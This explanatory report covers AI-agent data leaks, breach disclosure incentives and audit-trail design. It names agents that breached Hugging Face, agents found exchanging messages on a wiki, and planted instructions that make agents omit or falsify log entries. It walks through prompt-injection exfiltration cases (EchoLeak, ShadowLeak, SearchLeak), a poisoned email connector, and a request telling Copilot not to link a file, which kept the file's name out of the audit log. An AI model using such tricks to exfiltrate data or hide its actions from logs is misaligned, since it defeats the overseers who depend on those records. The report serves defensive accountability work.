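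The case may deter AI developers less than it first appears to. Prosecutors could rely on a federal investigation that was already under way and on hackers who had committed a felony. To prove misprision, they had to show that the hackers had intentionally accessed Uber's computers without authorisation. If an agent broke into a system and no person had intended it to, there might be no felony for anyone to conceal. But the court also held that Uber could not make the intrusion lawful afterwards by contract. A developer and its agent's victim probably could not do so either by agreeing later to call a real intrusion a security test.

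### Staff who are told to stay silent

*Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026) reports a survey of 1,200 IT and security staff in six countries. About half had experienced a breach or security incident in the previous year, and 55.2 per cent of those said someone had asked them to keep a breach confidential when it should have been disclosed. That is roughly 330 people, or a little over a quarter of the full sample. Bitdefender, which commissioned the survey and published the results on its blog, sells products to prevent breaches.

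Sussman compares this with 42 per cent in 2023 and 57.6 per cent in 2025 and sees a plateau, but the surveys are too different to support a trend. The 2023 survey covered just over 400 people at companies with at least 1,000 employees, according to Security Magazine, while Bitdefender's 2025 survey covered 1,200 people at companies with at least 500. Both earlier percentages refer to everyone surveyed, whereas the 2026 figure covers only people with a recent incident.

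Respondents also decided for themselves which breaches should have been disclosed, and a company's lawyers may have had good grounds to disagree. In 2023, 30 per cent said they had kept a breach confidential, fewer than the 42 per cent who had been told to. The surveys are decent evidence that pressure to keep breaches quiet is common, but they can't show how many breaches went unreported.

### How legal privilege shapes an investigation

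In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material prepared because a lawsuit seems likely. A breached company can try to get both protections for its investigation by having its lawyers hire the forensic investigators.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always wanted a written final report, and about half normally told the investigators not to write one, which leaves no report for an opponent in court to obtain. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5 per cent of cases. Several lawyers said they had changed their practice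 after a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report in 2020.

When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it closely. One asked for no adjectives or adverbs. Others removed recommendations, because a client that ignored them and was breached again would look negligent. Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report if the client's security had been good, so the worst failures tended to be poorly documented. Investigators complained that their advice reached the client's technical staff by word of mouth, with errors.

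Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot measure how common a practice is. They took notes because recording made participants uncomfortable, but they sent participants the findings to check. The legal pressure has continued since their study. In *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), the law firm Debevoise writes that courts have "increasingly chipped away" at protection for investigators' reports. The firm advises that a report is more likely to be protected if outside lawyers hired the investigator, and that sharing a protected document with an insurer can forfeit the protection.

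Legal privilege generally covers what people write to their lawyers about an event, but not the underlying facts. Software stores an agent's transcript in the ordinary course of business, so an opponent in a lawsuit could probably obtain it even if they couldn't obtain the lawyers' analysis of it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to store fewer transcripts.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting incident investigations, whether or not a lawyer runs them, in exchange for a duty to disclose specific forensic evidence. If an agent leaked the data, that evidence could include the relevant part of its transcript. This exchange seems sensible because it would let investigators write freely without letting the company hide what happened.

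### The choice not to look

A company can avoid choosing between disclosing a breach and concealing it by never learning of it. If it keeps few logs, or never reads them, it will discover few breaches. When outsiders expose a breach it missed, the company can truthfully say that it did not know, and it will probably pay less than a company that lied.

Suppose that exposure costs 12 million for a company that did not know, instead of the 30 million it costs a company that concealed. The expected costs per breach, in millions, are then:

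| Chance of exposure | Disclose | Know and conceal | Never find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 5 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 6 |

When the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, the company prefers disclosure to concealment, but it would rather not know about the breach at all. Higher penalties for concealment do not change this, because a company that does not know about a breach has concealed nothing. Not knowing stops being the better option only when the chance of exposure passes 42 per cent, or when the law also punishes the failure to look. HIPAA's reasonable-diligence standard and the GDPR's security duties both punish that failure to some extent.

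The table leaves out the main reason to look for leaks, which is that a company that knows about one can stop it and prevent the next. Most of the people interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues thought this benefit outweighed the legal risk, and that fear of lawsuits rarely stopped companies from testing their security. Several lawyers nevertheless described softening security assessments before a breach, which leaves a company without a clear record of its weaknesses. One received an assessment full of red warnings and told the assessors to leave it as a draft.

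An organisation can also lack logs without choosing to. In 2025 Microsoft decided not to notify customers about a flaw that had left entries out of the audit log for its Copilot assistant, so those customers could not know their records were incomplete.

### What differs for AI developers

A company whose data an outsider steals is a victim, if perhaps a careless one, but a developer whose own agent breaks into another company is the source of the harm, so its notice to the victim comes close to an admission. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, points out that hacking a company is a felony when a human does it, but that the law is unclear on whether an agent is an extension of its developer. Until courts settle that question, a developer can't estimate D reliably, and its lawyers have reason to assume it is high.

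OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time of the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, and Forlini expects the company's handling of the incident to affect the opening price. But a share offering also makes concealment riskier, because American securities law lets investors sue over material facts left out of the offering documents. The offering raises both D and E, and which rises more depends on the incident.

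Competition gives AI developers another reason to keep breaches quiet, one that an ordinary breached company seldom has. A full account of an incident can reveal what an unreleased model can do, and fixing the problem takes time and computing power from research. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A rival that had disclosed nothing would have felt less pressure to slow down. The first developer to disclose is probably hurt the most, since later ones can present their incidents as part of an industry-wide problem. Anthropic announced its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

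Developers may also fear that an incident will lead to new regulation. The intrusion quickly became a political matter. On 29 July, reporters questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about it on Capitol Hill.

OpenAI staff said at Black Hat that the company's investigation of the incident used AI to search more than 7 billion logs and took 3 million hours of processor time. Experts consulted by Forlini valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and she considers $7 million a safe estimate. OpenAI may not have spent extra money, because it could have taken the processors from its existing research budget.

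This is the cost of investigating, and OpenAI would have faced much of it even if it had told nobody. It is also small for a company of OpenAI's size. Lawsuits, a lower share price and slower research are more likely to discourage disclosure, but there are no public figures for any of them. Disclosure also exposed OpenAI to awkward questions about why it had not noticed sooner. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini he was "not really sure" why a leading laboratory would not monitor its agents' logs constantly.

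Despite these costs, developers have a reason to disclose breaches, because a reputation for candour helps persuade customers and governments to believe what they say about safety. Forlini reports that many people praised OpenAI's openness after the Black Hat talk. OpenAI received less praise when outside researchers traced thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, to an abandoned German wiki where they had been exchanging messages. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the researchers' report, told Axios in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki but none of the other sites the researchers listed, and promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

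OpenAI could not have kept the intrusion secret for long, because Hugging Face had already reported it to the FBI. With p that high, the formula favours disclosure almost regardless of how much it would harm the company. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a developer behaves when it alone knows about an incident. Anthropic's review is a better test, because the company published incidents it had found in its own transcripts. However, it began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure.

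### Honest reasons for delay

Some organisations delay reporting because they are still investigating, not to avoid blame. An investigation can take weeks, and an early account may be badly incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI added four services to the list of those its agents had breached, and Altman said the next day that there could be others. A developer can give a first notice and correct it later, as the SEC's rule already allows.

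An unpatched flaw is a good reason to keep technical details from the public, because a description of how the agent got in would help others get in the same way. It is also a good reason to tell the system's owner at once, since the owner usually has to fix it.

False alarms will be a particular problem with agents. An automated search of millions of transcripts will flag many harmless runs, and sending a notice for each would alarm people needlessly. Romanosky and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fred Cate's warning that people who receive too many notices stop paying attention to them. They also cite a survey in which 44 per cent of identity-theft victims had ignored breach letters. A developer can reasonably have a person check a flagged transcript before contacting anyone.

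Checking a transcript, patching a flaw and completing an investigation are temporary reasons for delay. A developer can record its reason and the date when it should expire, so that a regulator can later judge whether the reason was genuine. Many of the delays in 2026 could not be justified this way, because they arose before anyone had read the transcripts. Once a developer has confirmed whose data its agent took, it can notify that organisation privately while the wider investigation continues.

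## Hijacked assistants and missing log entries, 2023 to 2026

Before AI laboratories began disclosing their own incidents in July 2026, most public knowledge of leaks by AI agents came from security researchers. They attacked their own test accounts, reported the flaws they found to the vendor and usually published once the vendor had fixed them. Researchers gain from publishing and companies that have lost data have many reasons to keep quiet, so the public record from this period has many reports of flaws but very few named victims.

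In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat send parts of a user's conversation to an outside server. A year later he was among the researchers who found a way to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft patched that flaw but did not disclose how, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024).

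### Three demonstrations and the logs that could have shown them

In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Office. An outsider's email could make Copilot write a reply that caused the user's browser to send out private data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the data went first to a Microsoft Teams address, which the browser's rules allowed, and that a Microsoft server then passed it on to the attacker. Willison (2025), in a blog post about Ravia's article, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

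A customer that recorded full web addresses could have found the attacker's address and the stolen text inside the request. If it recorded only the names of the sites its employees visited, it would have seen a browser contacting Microsoft, which is routine in any office. Microsoft had Copilot's records and could have logged its own server's contact with the attacker. The user would probably have noticed nothing, because the attacker could make Copilot leave the planted email out of the sources it cited.

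Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and discovered further problems in May. When Aim published its research in June, Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected but did not explain how it had checked. Microsoft also said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss more cautiously told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer, which leaves open the possibility that someone had.

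The security firm Radware reported ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and published it that September. Deep Research reads websites and, if the user connects it, a Gmail inbox. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent send personal details from the inbox to an outside server. Radware's *ShadowLeak* stresses that the data left from OpenAI's cloud, so the customer's firewall and browser had nothing to record. The customer would still have had the planted email, and perhaps Google's record that ChatGPT had read the inbox, but the user had asked ChatGPT to read it.

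Only OpenAI, apart from the attacker, could have had a record of the data leaving, either in the agent's transcript or in a log of its outgoing requests. Searching those records for a victim's name could still have failed, because the researchers had made the agent encode the data before sending it.

A Radware spokesperson said the firm had not seen anyone exploit the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. This is weak evidence that no one did, since Radware could not see the traffic leaving OpenAI's servers. In its statement to The Record, OpenAI welcomed the research and did not mention victims.

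SearchLeak, a flaw that Varonis published in June 2026, affected Copilot's search of company data and required the victim to click a link. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out that filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot searched the victim's email and files, the browser sent the results to Microsoft's search engine Bing, and Bing's servers contacted the attacker's.

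Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) advises customers to look for Copilot search links that contain encoded instructions. A customer that had kept such links in its logs could have found the start of an attack, but it would probably have needed Microsoft's Bing records to confirm that the data had reached the attacker. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) notes that public evidence showed no active exploitation when Varonis published. But evidence of exploitation would have had to come from Microsoft or from a customer that had kept and read the right logs.

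### The altered Postmark connector

In September 2025 researchers found a real theft that had not required hijacking a model. AI assistants often use outside services through connectors, which are small programs that carry out their tool calls. Many connectors follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, had published the code of its connector. Someone copied the code and released it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages.

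The first fifteen versions worked normally. On 17 September the publisher released version 1.0.16, which sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security firm Koi found the change after its automated scanner flagged the new version's behaviour and its researchers read the code.

An agent's transcript would not have revealed this theft. The model called the connector to send an email to the right person, and the connector returned a confirmation that it had been sent. The connector's code added the extra recipient after the model had written its tool call. The evidence was in the email logs, which both Koi and Postmark told users to check. A user could have searched those logs for the outside address to find which emails had gone there, but hardly anyone had a reason to do so before Koi published its findings.

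The number of victims is unknown. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that about 300 organisations were using the connector, and estimated that they were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox reports 1,643 total downloads before the package's removal, so the weekly figure cannot have held for long. That total may include downloads of harmless earlier versions and repeat downloads by the same organisation.

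After Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new downloads, but installed copies would keep forwarding emails until their users removed them.

### What the Copilot audit log left out

An investigator usually starts with the audit log to find out which files an assistant has read. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Copilot log should record who used Copilot, when and in which application. It should also list every file, email or other item Copilot accessed to produce its answer, with the item's name and location and whether Copilot read or changed it. The documentation describes no field for where the data went afterwards, so even a complete log is better evidence of access than of exfiltration.

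On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file appearing in the audit log. He could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he calls the log "empty". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap more precisely as an audit event without the file's name. An employer could therefore see that someone had used Copilot but not which file it had read. The ordinary file-access log did not show the file either, because Microsoft does not log Copilot's reading of a file as the user opening it.

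Copilot can read only what the signed-in user can open, so the flaw did not give anyone access to new files. It helped people who misused the access they already had, such as an employee collecting documents before leaving for a competitor. Korman triggered the flaw by accident while trying to generate log entries for a product his company was developing, so other customers' logs probably had unintended gaps too.

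| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity describes the problem at the Black Hat conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman discovers the flaw and reports it to Microsoft |
| 7 July | Microsoft starts trying to reproduce it |
| 10 July | Korman finds that Copilot's behaviour has changed, although Microsoft has not told him of a fix |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells him that a full fix will follow on 17 August and that he may publish from 18 August |
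| 14 August | Microsoft tells him that it does not plan to disclose the flaw |
| 17 August | Microsoft completes the fix |
| 19 August | Korman's article appears |

Microsoft completed the fix 44 days after Korman's report, which is fairly quick, but about a year after Bargury's talk. heise online's *AI assistant* points out that attackers could have learned the trick from that talk.

### Microsoft's reasons and the critics' reply

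By Korman's account, he asked Microsoft when the flaw would get a CVE number, which would enter it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it gave numbers to flaws when customers had to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically.

Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's own policy. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft had promised CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft, which had not told him about any rating before, replied that it had rated the flaw "important", which is below "critical", so the promise did not apply.

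Korman accepts that the second answer is consistent with Microsoft's policy, but he thinks the policy is wrong. The CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quoted approvingly in 2024, recommend assigning a CVE number if a flaw could cause significant harm or "requires action or risk assessment" by someone other than the supplier. Customers had no software to install, but they did need to assess the risk of having relied on an incomplete log.

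Both of Microsoft's answers concern the CVE number, but the company could have notified its customers without issuing one. Korman argues that customers needed to know because some use the log to comply with HIPAA and others use it to investigate incidents or as evidence in lawsuits. A notice would have let customers check their other records before those expired. That seems reason enough to have sent one, even though it could not have restored the missing entries and might have alarmed many customers who had lost nothing.

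### Reopening an earlier finding

Suppose that Harrow Tools, the invented wholesaler, uses Copilot and investigated a departing salesman in June 2025. It searched the audit log for the customer list, found no entry under his name and closed the case. Because of the flaw, he could have asked Copilot for the list's contents without leaving an entry for the file, so the missing entry was weak evidence that he hadn't accessed the list. An entry would still have been good evidence that he had, since the flaw left file names out and is not known to have added false ones.

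Harrow could look for times when the salesman used Copilot and the log listed no file, but many harmless exchanges look the same. The separate compliance records of Copilot conversations, which Microsoft stores in users' mailboxes, might be a better source. Office 365 for IT Pros examined some of these records after the fix and could decode Copilot's full response. But Microsoft seemed to have changed what the records contained, so those from June may not include the full response.

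Older records may also have expired, because Microsoft's standard audit service keeps them for 180 days by default. On 18 August 2025, those records went back only to 19 February, but the flaw had existed since at least August 2024. A customer on the default setting had no audit records left to recheck from the first six months of that period.

A hospital could face a harder problem than Harrow. If it had relied on Copilot's log to rebut HIPAA's presumption of a breach, the hospital would have been missing part of its evidence without knowing.

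The logging flaw may also have weakened the evidence about EchoLeak. Both flaws existed in early 2025, and an EchoLeak attacker could tell Copilot not to cite the planted email. Korman kept a file's name out of the log in a similar way, by telling Copilot to leave out the reference to it. He tested files, so it is uncertain whether emails also disappeared from the log. If they did, a customer searching its audit log for an EchoLeak attack could have missed the most important entry, the record of the planted email.

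After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros made a request like Korman's and found that the log listed the files. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in late August 2025 Microsoft was also failing to log four kinds of administrative change in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and turned off its detailed conversation log without the audit log recording either change.

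Microsoft fixed all four by early October, but in November Datadog found that two were again missing from the log. They were still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog had found the gap by making the changes itself, waiting 24 hours and comparing the log with Microsoft's documentation. Any customer can run this test, and the result gives some idea of how far to trust a log search that finds nothing.

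### What "no evidence of exfiltration" is worth

If 1,000 companies each have a 10 per cent chance of having had a leak, about 100 of them will have had one. Investigators who examine every company and find half of the leaks will report about 50 and tell the other 950 companies that they found no evidence of a leak. About 50 of those 950 will have had one, so a company that receives this result still has a 5.3 per cent chance of having had a leak.

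More generally, let p be the chance of a leak before anyone looks, and q the chance that a leak would leave a trace that the investigators find. If investigators never report a leak that did not happen, the chance of a leak after they find nothing is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The top of the fraction is the chance that a leak happened and the investigators missed it. The bottom is the chance that they find nothing, whether or not there was a leak. The table gives the results for three values of p and q.

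| Chance of finding a leak (q) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

When q is zero, the investigation has no effect on the estimate, however long it took. The starting chance, p, also matters. If a company already knows that an intruder had a working login, p might be 50 per cent. The chance that data left is then still 9.1 per cent after a search that catches nine leaks in ten finds nothing.

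Investigators can easily overestimate q, because several things have to go right. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the system recorded the leak, an 80 per cent chance that the record survived, and a 70 per cent chance that an investigator recognised it, q is only about 0.5.

In June, Harrow might have put p at 10 per cent and q at 0.9, which left a 1.1 per cent chance that the salesman had taken the list. Suppose Harrow then learns that, because of the Copilot flaw, half the traces it expected to find would have been missing. That lowers q to 0.45 and raises the chance about fivefold, to 5.8 per cent, although Harrow has learned nothing new about the salesman. If he knew the trick and used it, q was close to zero.

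False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring, because fewer of the companies without a leak get a clean result. If investigators wrongly report a leak at a fifth of the companies that had none, the 5.3 per cent rises to 6.5 per cent.

For a ShadowLeak victim searching its own network logs, q was practically zero because the data had never crossed its network. OpenAI could have run a much better search. A vendor's assurance can therefore be much better evidence than a customer's own investigation, provided the vendor explains which records it searched and how far back they went, since customers cannot estimate q without that information.

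The best reason to think few people exploited these flaws is probably that exploitation was unlikely to begin with. Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, and most attackers have easier methods.

A low probability of a leak at each customer is not enough to conclude that no customer had one. If 10,000 customers each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers therefore needs much stronger evidence than a statement that a single customer was probably safe.

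## What an audit trail for an agent must record

An audit trail is a set of records that lets someone else establish later what an agent did, when, and on whose authority. If a search of those records finds no leak, that is reassuring only if the records would have shown one. Whether they would depends on choices someone made before the leak, often while setting up the agent for an unrelated purpose.

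*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends the idea to a model's whole lifecycle, including the approvals and exceptions that people granted. In one of its invented examples, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank then needs to know which version of the model was live and who had approved it, but in many companies these details are scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and emails. Someone investigating a leak has the same problem, because the agent's permissions may have changed since the leak.

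### The fields and the questions they answer

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight things about each action, from what the model proposed to what changed as a result. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a similar record for every point where data enters or leaves the model's input, its memory or the outside world. The table draws on both. Its last column gives the default under OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does.

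| What to record | Question it answers about a leak | OpenTelemetry default |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version, with settings and tools | Which software acted, and could other runs have done the same? | Model name, if available |
| User and delegated authority | Who asked for the task, and did anyone approve this action? | Not in the record of a tool call |
| Instructions | Did the agent follow its task or exceed it? | No |
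| Retrieved material | What did the model read, and did it include planted instructions? | No |
| Each tool call, with arguments and result | What did the agent do, with which data, and did it work? | Tool name, without arguments or result |
| Credential used | How did the agent get in, and what else could it have opened? | Not in the record of a tool call |
| Destination | Who may now have the data? | Only if someone turns on arguments |
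| Time | In what order did things happen, and which entries in other logs match? | Yes |

A tool call needs more than one entry, because the model only requests an action. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore separate the proposed action, the command that ran and its effect. If a filter blocks an email the model proposed, an investigator who sees only the proposal may report a leak that never happened.

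Shah and Kathrotia would record how many times an agent has acted on each approval, because an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times. With that count, an investigator could see that an agent had sent three emails when the manager had approved only one.

The version field should cover each tool's code as well as the model, since even a full record of tool calls would not have shown that the Postmark connector had been altered. Bindschaedler and colleagues also record a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each tool package the agent loads. Once Koi had identified the malicious version, a company with those hashes could have listed every run that used it.

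The model should not write these records itself, since it may misreport what it read or did. Shah and Kathrotia have the scaffolding write them and keep the log where the agent cannot change it. The blog post *When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026) describes how a planted instruction can make an agent leave out or falsify entries if the agent can write to its own log.

### What tracing tools and cloud services keep by default

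OpenTelemetry's conventions specify which details tracing software should record about each operation. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* made it optional to record tool call arguments, tool call results and the documents an agent retrieved. It also said that software should not record instructions, user messages or model outputs by default. The reasons it gave were the material's sensitivity, size and storage cost. The conventions are still in development and have since moved to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*.

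Suppose Harrow Tools, the invented wholesaler, had used these defaults when its agent emailed the customer list to the wrong Jon Marsh. The trace would show four tool calls, including a file search and an email, with their times and no errors, but not Marsh's address, the name of the file or the manager's request. Although an engineer could use the trace to find out why the agent was slow, an investigator could not tell from it that anything had leaked.

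The large cloud services had similar defaults in 2025. Amazon's Bedrock, which runs models for other companies, did not log prompts and responses until the customer turned logging on. Amazon's general activity log kept a searchable history of management events for 90 days. Google Cloud left most logs of access to data off. If a customer turned them on, Google kept them for 30 days by default. Microsoft's Azure collected detailed logs of its OpenAI service only after the customer chose where to send them.

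*When the AI lies to its own logs* gives seven to thirty days as the usual lifetime of relevant data in many deployments. This is a practitioner's estimate, but it is consistent with Anthropic's 2025 default of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days. A deployer that has never changed the default settings will probably have a record with little detail that covers only the past few weeks of its agent's activity.

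### How a hash chain reveals a change

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to its entries. Most such logs use a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and even a small change to the data gives a different code. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so its own hash depends on every earlier entry.

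Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which nobody can work by hand. A toy version is enough to follow the steps: multiply the previous hash by 31, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 000. Harrow's log might then contain these entries:

| Entry | Number recorded | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rows opened | 20 | 000 | 020 |
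| 2. Customer records emailed | 3,100 | 020 | 720 |
| 3. Messages sent | 1 | 720 | 321 |

For the second entry, 31 × 20 + 3,100 is 3,720, which gives 720. For the third, 31 × 720 + 1 is 22,321, which gives 321.

Suppose someone at Harrow changes the 3,100 to 20 to make the leak look small. The second entry's hash becomes 31 × 20 + 20, or 640. The third entry still contains 720, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch. The person could replace that 720 with 640, but the third entry's hash would then change from 321 to 841. In a longer log they would have to recalculate every later entry too, and the final hash would no longer match any copy someone else had saved.

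Changing 3,100 to 2,100 leaves the toy function's hash at 720, because only the last three digits count. SHA-256 has so many possible outputs that nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain of 10,000 entries by tampering with it at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. They closed this gap by sealing the log in batches of 100. Their software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, called the root, remains. Someone can later prove that an entry belongs to the batch by producing about seven other hashes, without disclosing the other 99 entries.

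The full system added about 48 microseconds per entry and stored each one in 512 bytes. Most of the test data was synthetic, but the overhead was also small on five real runs of a coding agent, so speed is a poor reason to go without a tamper-evident log.

### What a hash chain cannot reveal

Whoever controls the whole log can rewrite it from the altered entry onwards. If nobody outside Harrow has a copy of the original hashes, a chain ending in 841 looks as valid as one ending in 321. Harrow can prevent this only by regularly giving its latest hash to someone it does not control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. Bindschaedler and colleagues published their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Their checks caught all ten attempts to pass off a second version of the log as the original when a hash had been published, and none when it had not.

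An entry can be rewritten until someone publishes the next hash. With one entry a second and one hash for every 100 entries, that happens every 100 seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing hashes for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They recommend a public blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. For a company's internal audits, they consider it sufficient to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

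A hash chain does not reveal actions that the system never logged. If Harrow's agent sent a second email through a tool that bypassed the recorder, the next logged action would take the next number, and every hash would match. A hash chain also would not have revealed the flaw that left file names out of Microsoft's Copilot log, because it would have preserved the incomplete entries as they were written.

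The best check for missing entries is a record that someone else keeps. If Harrow's log lists 40 emails and its email service lists 41, the log is missing one. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove to outsiders that the code is unmodified, but they leave this to future work.

A chain also doesn't check whether an entry was true when it was written. Once an attacker controls the computer that writes the log, every new entry may be false, and the chain protects only the earlier ones.

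### Finding the responsible step

A complete transcript can run to hundreds of steps, and somebody still has to find the step where the agent went wrong. Researchers have mostly tested ways of finding it on agents that failed a task, because failures are easier to collect than leaks, but the work is similar. In Harrow's case the leak happened at the fourth step, when the agent sent the email, but the mistake came earlier, when it chose between two people called Marsh.

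*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and labels the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. It then tests three ways of using a language model to identify them. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent but only 14.2 per cent for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Researchers now use this collection, Who&When, as a standard test.

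Later methods do considerably better. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first have a model work out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their source and forward to their effects. On the 184 failures in Who&When, their method found the exact step in 48.9 to 52.7 per cent of cases, depending on which of three recent models they used. Newer models alone do not explain the gain, because the same three models scored only 14.7 to 17.9 per cent when they were given the whole transcript at once, which was one of the original approaches.

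The gain nearly disappears if an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. The whole-transcript approach then scores 60.9 to 72.8 per cent, and DeFA 69.0 to 71.7 per cent. Someone who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore gain little from DeFA.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of system. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2 per cent on the part of Who&When from automatically generated systems, but 29.3 per cent on the part from human-designed systems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original figures for the two parts as 25.5 and 8.8 per cent.

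Higher scores on a newer test, Who&When Pro, are less impressive than they look. DeFA found the exact step in 76.3 to 80.3 per cent of 300 text transcripts from it, but the whole-transcript approach also scored about 70 per cent. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. The step with the error is therefore known for certain, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because methods already solve nearly all of them.

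*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* warns that if the step labelled as the decisive mistake tends to come at a similar point in each run, a method can score well by guessing that point, regardless of what the transcript contains. The paper therefore measures how much a method improves on such a guess.

Some cases may have no single right answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts independently label the decisive step for the test in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. The experts' first-round agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An investigator should probably treat an automated answer as a suggestion of where to start reading.

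### What missing fields cost

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the missing fields matter. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including everything each agent received and produced. A model with tools for searching the transcript found the decisive step in 30 per cent of cases. This fell to 19 per cent without the agents' inputs, and to 17 per cent when the description of the system was also removed. The model's accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66 to 54 per cent.

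Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested whether language models could trace failures using logs with fewer fields. They generated 216 faulty runs, in which one component chose the wrong record early on and the mistake took effect only later, plus 96 normal runs. With the full logs, five language models found the original mistake in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of cases. With only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, the models still detected almost every failure, but none found its origin in more than 0.5 per cent of cases. Zhu and Pu chose those fields conservatively, so a deployer that turned on the optional ones would probably do better.

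The near-perfect detection in this test would not extend to many leaks, because each faulty run ended with a failed check whose result the models could see. When Harrow's agent emailed the wrong Marsh, every step succeeded, so a record with little detail would not have shown the leak or its cause.

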